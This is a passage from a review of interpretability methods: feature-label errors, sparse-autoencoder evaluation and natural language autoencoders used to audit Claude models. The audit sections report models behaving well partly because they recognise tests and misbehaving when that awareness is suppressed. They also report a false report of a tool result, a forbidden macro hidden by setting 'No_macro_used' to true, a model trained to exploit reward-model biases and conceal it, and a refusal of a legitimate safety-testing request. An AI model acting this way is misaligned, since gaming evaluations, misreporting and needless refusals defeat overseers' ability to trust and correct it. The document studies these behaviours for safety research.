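Ameisen and colleagues had first tried to label these features from ordinary passages of text, and made numerous mistakes. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because numbers ending in 5 followed it in the passages. Both labels fit those passages equally well. They are easy to tell apart on the grid, where 200 of the 10,000 problems pair a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, while 1,000 have a sum ending in 5. Someone using the wrong label would expect the feature to be active on 37+58 and would place it one step too late in the circuit.

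The researchers also confused features for approximate size that differed in precision. They struggled to tell whether a feature was really limited to a few inputs or only seemed to be because those inputs were so common in the sample.

Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse in less orderly areas such as refusal, where a dictionary may contain dozens of features that differ only slightly. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse and plot the features over all of them. They suspect that broad names such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" cover features that do different jobs at different depths of the model. They are extrapolating from arithmetic, but the reasoning is sound. Researchers mislabel features even in arithmetic, where the possible meanings are few and exact, so they are more likely to do so where meanings overlap.

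Such mistakes occur in ordinary text. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined open dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. A feature with the automatic label "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responds to the letters "coff". When they suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labelled as referring to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was active on a photographer's "exposure". They also found features that matched their labels well, including one for regret and sadness and one for lists. They present the mislabelled features as examples and give no error rate.

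In several known cases, the label describes a meaning, but the feature responds to a spelling or a single word. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest activations are consistently on the word "forever". In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature labelled as third-person singular verbs detects "Hates" in film titles. Another, labelled as instructions for web development, detects code in the programming language Dart, and text written to match the web development label did not activate it at all. Both papers introduce new labelling methods and present selected cases in which the older labels did badly.

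### One description for many features

A label can also be true of a feature without identifying it, because several distinct features can have the same label. This is the reverse of polysemanticity, and McCann (2026) calls it *descriptive collision* in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

McCann reanalysed the labels experts wrote by hand for features in the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues. The 722 features, from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features spread over 18 combinations of layer and model component.

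The remaining ambiguity can be measured in bits. If $N$ features have labels and $n_a$ of them share label $a$, the average uncertainty about which feature a label refers to is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a.$$

A label shared by eight equally likely features leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about which one it refers to, and a unique label leaves none. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits. The experts' labels provide 6.65 bits, and the remaining 2.85 are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

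The 82.1 per cent figure is neither an error rate nor an estimate for dictionaries in general. The experts labelled features from circuits for a few tasks, including subject–verb agreement, so grammatical number recurs often. A random sample of features would cover more topics, but a full dictionary has far more than 722 features to name, which makes repetition more likely. McCann also pooled two language models, which raises the figure, because a plural-noun feature in one ought to have the same name as a plural-noun feature in the other. Counting only identical strings lowers it, because "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" are treated as different labels.

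The experts' notes contain some of the detail missing from the labels. Among the features labeled "plural nouns", the notes describe one as active in algebra, another in scientific contexts and another in several languages. McCann expects automatic labeling to give different features the same label at least as often as the experts did, but has not measured this.

### A score for telling features apart

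The usual scores can't reveal this problem. McCann proves that two features with the same label must receive the same detection score if they are active on exactly the same test passages. This is nearly true by definition, and no description of what activates those two features could distinguish them anyway. The practical difficulty is with features that differ on passages the test rarely includes.

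Suppose one feature is active on passages about tennis technique and another on passages about tennis results, and both have the label "tennis". Few of the random passages in a detection test mention tennis, so "tennis" will score well for both features, and a more precise label would score almost no higher.

McCann's proposed *discrimination score* compares each feature with the $k$ others that are active on the most similar sets of texts:

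$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g=1}^{k} P\big(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big).$$

Here $t^+$ is a passage that activates the feature but not its neighbour $g$, and $t^-$ is a passage that activates $g$ but not the feature. $J$ is a language model's estimate, based on the label, of how likely the feature is to be active on a passage. With the label "tennis", the model would give $t^+$ the higher estimate about half the time. With "tennis technique", it should do so much more often. Ma and colleagues tested labels on sentences that resemble the activating ones, whereas each comparison here involves a specific neighbouring feature.

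With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, one label requires 32 comparisons. McCann did not run the test, so nobody knows how existing labels would do on it. A correction that needs less computation divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would turn a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" into 0.009. This seems too crude, because it penalises features that should share a label, and a labelling model could avoid the penalty by varying its wording.

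### When two features deserve the same name

McCann acknowledges that some collisions may be harmless. When the dictionaries for several layers each have a feature for the same concept, those features can reasonably share a label. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in more than one layer. Nobody has checked how many of the collisions are real duplicates.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) searched more than 600 sparse autoencoders for pairs of features with nearly the same decoder direction. Such features look like duplicates because they add almost the same thing to the reconstruction. On average, 21.5 per cent of these pairs were active at largely separate positions in the text. In another 15.3 per cent, the positions of one feature fell largely within those of the other. The remaining pairs fit neither pattern, but they are not necessarily duplicates.

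In one pair of features, from a dictionary for Pythia-160M, the first is active on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". In the test text they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations on the same set of prompts, both raised the score of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61, and their effects on the output as a whole were nearly parallel. The two features should therefore have different labels if labels describe what activates a feature, but they could reasonably count as duplicates and share a label if labels describe what a feature does.

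Zhang and Wang call this pattern *feature sharding*. For example, a model might have a single direction for colour while the dictionary has several colour features, each active in a different kind of context. A circuit would then show only the feature for the current context, and a reader might think the context mattered to the computation when only the dictionary separates colour by context.

Near-duplicates are most common among the most active features, where they do the most harm. Zhang and Wang ranked features by their average share of the total activation. In the typical dictionary, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Their labels were also slightly worse. When a language model used a label to rank three passages by activation, it got the order exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the top quarter and 64.1 per cent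 for the rest. Guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time. The gap between the two groups was absent in two of the seven dictionary designs.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

When a label fails, the problem may be the label or the feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool to help people decide which. They used it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with labels from three language models. Three researchers experienced in interpretability each spent about two hours with the tool. They compared passages that activate a feature with its labels, then assigned the feature to one of five categories.

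A feature could be classified as well explained. If it was not, the labels might have missed a pattern in spelling or form, or a pattern in topic or tone. The other two categories are for faults in the dictionary. "Noisy activation" means that the passages have no coherent pattern, and "incoherent splitting" means that two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

In their final results, the experts classed 45 to 51 per cent of the features as well explained. Most of the others had noisy activations, so by this count better labelling would fix only a minority of the failures.

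However, each expert gave a final category by hand to only about a hundred features, and classifiers extended these judgements to the other 99 per cent. For individual features, the classifier used only 11 summary numbers, such as label scores and activation statistics, and none of the text. To check the results, one of the researchers who built the tool made reference judgements for 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The last two columns of the table show how well each expert's results matched these reference judgements, measured by F1 averaged over the five categories.

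| Expert | Judged by hand | Well explained, all features | Noisy, all features | F1, judged by hand | F1, judged by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 51% | 43% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 85 | 46% | 45% | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 106 | 45% | 46% | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The classifiers did poorly, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the reference set consists of features the tool showed the experts, and the tool was designed to show them many ambiguous ones. Still, the percentages for the full dictionary are rough at best. The experts judged only 18 to 24 per cent of the features they reviewed by hand to be noisy, about half the share in the final results, but their sample was not random, so their figure is not a good estimate for the dictionary either.

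The claim that features cause most of the failures has better support. Excluding split pairs, the experts rejected 21, 29 and 31 features by hand, and blamed noise for 69 to 81 per cent of those rejections. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. They disagreed mainly about how strict to be when calling a feature well explained or noisy.

Calling a feature "noisy" also means only that a person found no pattern in it. One expert first rejected the suggested label "missing" because few passages seemed to match it, but accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues concede that features best described by their effect on the output may need their own category.

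One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. This resembles the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found with "short". Each label accurately described its feature's passages, so neither label alone showed the gap. An expert noticed it only by reading the two sets of passages side by side.

### Why examples cannot settle a label

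The general problem behind all these cases is that more than one description will always fit, however many examples researchers collect. Suppose a feature is active on 36+59, 16+29 and 46+19. These examples fit "6 plus 9", but also "the sum ends in 5", "the first number is even" and "the last digits add up to more than 9". If the feature turns out to be inactive on 27+58, that rules out "the sum ends in 5" and "the last digits add up to more than 9", but not "the first number is even". Testing 38+51 could rule that out too, but other descriptions would still fit, such as "6 plus 9, except in sums above 150".

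The same evidence can fit more than one explanation, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the idea to interpretability and calls it "a structural feature of inference from finite evidence" that better methods can't remove. More varied evidence, such as interventions and unfamiliar kinds of text, can rule out some explanations.

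People usually deal with the problem by preferring the description that seems most natural. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to justify that preference. He defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet everyone expects emeralds to be green after that time too. "Grue" has the more complicated definition only because it is defined in terms of "green" and "blue". If "bleen" means blue before that time and green afterwards, then "green" can be defined as grue before it and bleen afterwards.

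*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects this puzzle to neural networks. One familiar answer is that green things seem similar to people because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. A network has no such history, so it may generalise in ways that would seem strange to people. Feature dictionaries contain categories as odd as grue, such as "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". A labeller who looked only at passages that activate this feature would naturally leave out the exception.

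A label is therefore a hypothesis about a feature, but it can still be useful, because researchers rarely need to exclude every alternative. Someone who wants a feature to detect requests for malware needs to know whether it misses disguised requests, and can test that directly. *Causality is Key* describes a similar attitude from the philosophy of science, constructive empiricism, in which people accept a theory because it predicts successfully, without assuming that it describes hidden reality. A researcher could likewise use a feature without believing that the model has the concept in its label. Successful prediction isn't enough for labels in the addition circuit, because "6 plus 9" and "sum ends in 5" imply different accounts of how the model gets its answer.

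### Concepts without words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that no existing phrase correctly labels some machine concepts, and that people will have to invent new words for them. They recommend new words even when an ordinary word seems to fit. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write $\text{sentiment}_M$, with $M$ for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

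Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a longer description can express anything a new word could. They accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy to use and hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin convenient terms, but it doesn't show that ordinary language can't express the concepts. Another objection is that machine concepts will come to match human ones as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the two to diverge once machines surpass people, since those machines will do things people can't yet do.

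In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the small model Gemma 3 4B. They trained only the word's vector, until asking for an answer described by that word produced a single sentence. When asked for synonyms, the model suggested "lack", among other words. Asking it for "a lack answer" then cut its answers from 43 sentences on average to 16. The same request cut the median answer of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word. Both models evidently connect "lack" with brevity, which a person reading the word as a label would be unlikely to guess.

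On average across seven concepts, the new words produced 92 per cent of the intended change in the answers, the model's longer descriptions of those words produced 83 per cent, and the best single-word synonyms produced only 39 per cent. Longer descriptions in ordinary English therefore did nearly as well as the new words, which favours the objection, but short labels did much worse. For a new word that made the model say "like" very often, even the longer description produced only 32 per cent. People had chosen all seven concepts, which also included flattery and wrong answers, and could already name them, so the experiment can't show whether models have concepts that people lack.

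Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts people may not have by studying a program that taught itself to play chess far better than any person. They searched its activations for directions that separated the plans it chose from worse ones. They kept a direction if a weaker version of the program could learn from positions that illustrated it, and if it matched the program's own games better than human games.

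Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Next, they studied the program's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a label or an explanation. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Every grandmaster improved, though one only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

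Schut and colleagues say that the concepts they found in AlphaZero are hard to name without oversimplifying them. They roughly describe one as dynamic manoeuvring of pieces across the whole board. In their example position, most players would continue attacking the king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The description alone would give a reader little idea when to play such a move.

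The results suggest that people can learn a concept they have no word for if they see enough good examples, but the study is only a proof of concept. The numbers are small, and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think such experienced players would be less prone to this. All of the grandmasters studied puzzles built around concepts, so their scores can't distinguish that general habit from knowledge of a particular concept.

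Researchers could run a similar test on a dictionary feature by having people study passages that activate it, without a label, and then predict its activations on new text. Language would be harder than chess in one respect, because the grandmasters could learn from a definite answer, the move AlphaZero chose. The chess concepts were also unusually learnable, because selecting for teachability had removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The grandmasters' success therefore does not indicate how many of a machine's concepts people could learn.

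## Audits of deployed models and explanations written by a trained model

Developers already use feature labels when they decide whether a model is safe to release. With each new Claude model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Since 2025, several of these cards have included evidence from labelled features. Much of that evidence concerns whether a model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests.

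### A feature for "fake or suspicious content"

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never took the chance, but in more than 80 per cent of cases it remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

To see what training had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared average feature activations in an early version and the final one. A language model wrote most of the feature labels, but the researchers labeled features of particular interest themselves, based on example passages and promoted tokens. On the honeypot prompts, activation rose most for the feature labeled "fake or suspicious content", which is active on false statements and made-up terms and promotes the tokens "fake",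 "fraud" and "suspicious". The researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own written suspicions can't explain the rise.

They singled out this feature and three others related to fictional content, machine-generated text, and rationalism and AI safety. But the full rankings also include features with no obvious connection to the tests. On tests about financial crimes, the feature whose activation rose most was "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", and "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" came fourth. A rise in activation is therefore weak evidence that a feature affects the model's behavior.

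The researchers got better evidence by intervening on the model. They suppressed ten features related to fakery, fiction, illusions and tests, and four directions computed from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. All 14 edits made the model remark on testing less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, from zero to at most 8 or 9 per cent. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions.

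The effect varied between tests. In scenarios about sabotaging research, the edits led to misaligned actions in at most a few of 50 cases, and in scenarios about financial crimes they led to none. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots without any editing. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. The researchers tuned the strength of the edits by hand to get the largest effects while keeping the model coherent, so the 8 or 9 per cent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test.

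The label is also consistent with another explanation. Some honeypots involve hidden payments or falsified records, and a feature that promotes "fraud" might help the model detect wrongdoing as well as staged scenarios. Suppressing it could then cause misconduct even if the model had not detected that the scenario was staged. Anthropic considers a similar explanation and thinks it less likely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features' examples don't suggest ethical concepts. That argument is more convincing for the paired prompts than for the "fake or suspicious content" feature. A better check would compare the feature's activation on news reports of real fraud with its activation on scenarios that are obviously staged but innocent.

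In 1,000 replies generated without any editing by an earlier version of the model, the activations of the four main features distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance when the model had not mentioned a test.

### Deception that came after the answer

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a case in which labels alone might have led researchers to wrongly accuse the model of lying. The model had to run code to answer an arithmetic question, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected a deliberate lie.

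An attribution graph suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that an "ends in 91" feature from that point outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The deception features became active only after the model had written its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had not planned to deceive anyone, but that it recognised afterwards that its report was false.

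The same card uses features in several other investigations:

| What the features represent | Where they were active | What Anthropic concluded | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | On an English message that an early version answered in Russian, starting before the word "vodka" | The model took the user for a Russian speaker | Generated explanations of the activations |
| Being tested | On about 1 in 1,000 training transcripts | Some training tasks looked like tests | The model usually said so in its reasoning |
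| Harmful or deceptive requests | On a legitimate request to make safety tests more realistic, before the model refused | The model really took the request to be harmful | Generated explanations of the activations |

No experiment changed the feature behind any of these three findings. Anthropic used four directions in its steering experiments on test awareness in Opus 4.6, all from paired prompts. Suppressing the direction that contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, and suppressing the others had much smaller effects.

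Later labels are even easier to overinterpret. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features called "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The second feature might be active because a passage is about guilt, so its activation alone would not show that the model was in a state of guilt or shame.

### Replacing the dictionary with English

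The generated explanations used in these audits come from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes them in full. In an NLA, one model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs alone. An NLA has no fixed list of features.

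Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and it then writes a text $t$. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads $t$, and a learned linear transformation converts its state at the last token into the reconstruction $R(t)$. Training minimises the average of

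$$\|h - R(t)\|^2,$$

with every activation $h$ first scaled to length 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser can't learn that way, because its choice of words is not a smooth function of its weights, so the researchers use reinforcement learning. If the verbaliser writes two texts for the same activation, and their reconstructions have errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training makes texts like the first more likely.

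A low reconstruction error does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by having Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They train the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. A penalty later keeps the verbaliser's writing close to this style. After the initial training, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60 to 80 per cent.

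### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. They evaluated the NLAs on five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores generally improved during training, though sometimes only a little. For example, the Opus NLA's score on a classification test rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The Opus NLA had the worst reconstructions of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests. The models differ in other ways, but this result is a reason not to use reconstruction quality to measure how informative the text is.

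They also checked whether the explanations carried a private code between the two halves of the NLA. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points, or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But many of the individual statements are false. For one text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus NLA's statements about a text were accurate 64 per cent of the time when they described its theme, 28 per cent when they named a person or thing, and 24 per cent when they gave a detail. Training did not reduce the rate of false statements. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise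 reading the explanations for repeated themes.

The themes led to some useful discoveries. For the message that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model wrote nothing about misleading anyone.

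The researchers mainly used the method to look for a model's unstated suspicions that it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as showing such a suspicion if the explanation of any one of them referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced the method, reports a rate of 26 per cent for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1 per cent for conversations with real users.

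These rates depend heavily on the rule for counting. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of replies would count as aware, because each reply has 50 explanations and a single mention is enough. The low rate for real conversations suggests that such random errors are rare. But an explanation also counted if it only described a task as "consistent with swebench task format", and recognising a format does not require awareness of being tested.

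The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it found fewer aware replies than a count based on the model's own words, because 50 tokens are a small part of a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates only for comparisons. The rates moved as expected when they steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and stayed the same or fell when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic.

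### An audit with a planted motive

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave for an earlier experiment. Its training texts described an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. One bias led it to add chocolate to recipes. An automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models.

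Auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias, which the NLA explanations sometimes mentioned directly.

The NLA had one advantage over the sparse autoencoder because both of its halves started as copies of the misbehaving model, so their weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. Neither tool's training data included the study. The verbaliser may have drawn on this knowledge when an activation contained only a hint of the study. That would still help an auditor, but the text would be weaker evidence of what the activation contained. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from an NLA at a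 later layer mentioned specific biases but never connected them to reward models.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, so researchers can't apply an NLA to every token of a long transcript.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

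*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurate reconstruction doesn't make an explanation true. Suppose a natural language autoencoder writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second claim, about what the state does, could be false without lowering the score.

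*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports experiments on the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B that support this argument. The researchers trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) from Claude's usual descriptions and another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent. But when Claude Opus 4.8 checked the explanations against the original texts, it found only 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's statements true, and 0.7 per cent of the second's.

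False text can support good reconstruction because parts of it are informative. Even Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each explanation, which covers those words, reached 67 per cent. Reinforcement learning did remove useless content. When Claude's descriptions all ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence soon disappeared from the explanations. But in the ordinary NLA, the share of true statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning. These NLAs were far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages don't apply to it, but they show that an NLA can reconstruct well from text that is almost entirely false.

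The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation and used it to steer the model. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. Opus 4.6 also seems to plan the rabbit couplet in advance. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the explanation, the model ended its line with the new rhyme about half the time, though the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

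A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, then asked for an odd number in the user message. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edited explanation contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the steering seems to have affected something that influences the choice. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behavior, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of Opus 4.6.

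Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but point out that the evidence comes from the steering and not from the reconstruction score, since a false description that led to the same activation would score the same. They add that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, all of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

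This seems right, but the reply still has some merit, because the reconstructor makes the test easy to run. Šekrst and Geld suggest using it routinely. A researcher would edit the part of an explanation about what a state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is not evidence for that part. Otherwise, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior matches the edited explanation.

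### Labels written from a direction alone

*SAEVerbalizer* keeps the dictionary but has a trained model write the labels. The researchers add a feature's direction $d_i$ to the model's activations at one layer, and the model writes a short phrase from that direction alone, without seeing example passages. They trained the later layers of Gemma 3 models on up to 48,000 existing Neuronpedia labels, after a language model had filtered out the poor ones.

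The score is the share of unseen features for which a language model judged that the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version used the 27-billion-weight model and scored 52.3 per cent on features that met the training standard and 56.1 per cent on those that met a stricter one. It scored 80.5 per cent on 200 strictly selected features from the start of the dictionary, which the dictionary's nested design prioritises. The same model scored less than 3 per cent without training. Larger models scored higher, and versions that used earlier layers generally did too.

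The trained model could also label features from a smaller dictionary for the same layer, with agreement between 56.5 and 65.9 per cent. Labelling features of the 1-billion-weight model required only a matrix to translate their directions. Agreement was slightly higher than for a labeller trained on that model itself, though still between 17 and 39 per cent.

The trained model's labels can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's labels are guesses too. Sometimes the trained model does better. For example, it gave the label "forever" to a feature for that word, which Neuronpedia had described too broadly. But training on Neuronpedia's labels could also pass on their mistakes. The researchers trained each version only once, so the effect of chance is unknown.

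A feature's direction also doesn't show when the encoder activates the feature. A label based only on the direction is therefore written without evidence of exceptions, such as the word "short", which doesn't activate the "starts with S" feature.

The trained model will label almost anything. Given the sum of a feature for love and a feature for coffee, it wrote "love of coffee", which is encouraging. But when the researchers reversed the direction of a feature for "lessons learned", it wrote "lesson plan". A feature's activation is never negative, so there are no passages to check that label against.

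### Omissions and inventions

Short labels usually fail by leaving something out, such as an exception, a second meaning or the feature's effect on the output. The label stays the same wherever the feature is active, so the mistake repeats and researchers can find it. They can test one label on thousands of passages, including near misses and passages that activate similar features. They can also suppress the feature and compare the effect with that of suppressing random features, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5.

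Generated explanations more often fail by adding unsupported claims. Each explanation is new, so testing one reveals little about the next. A fluent paragraph may combine a correct theme with an invented name and an unsupported motive, so each part needs a separate check. Anyone can compare statements about the text with the text itself, and can compare explanations from neighbouring tokens to see whether a theme persists. Checking a statement about what the model is doing requires an intervention or evidence from outside the NLA, such as an attribution graph or the training data.

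Agreement between a feature's label and a generated explanation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both describe what an activation contains without showing how the model uses it. In the rigged-tool case, both indicated deception, but researchers needed the attribution graph to learn where the answer had come from.

Šekrst and Geld argue that outside evidence is scarcest where auditors most need it. The researchers could confirm their guess about the Russian reply because they had access to the faulty training data. In the audit game, they knew the hidden motive because it had been planted. Auditors of a deployed model with a hidden aim would have no such evidence to check their conclusions against.
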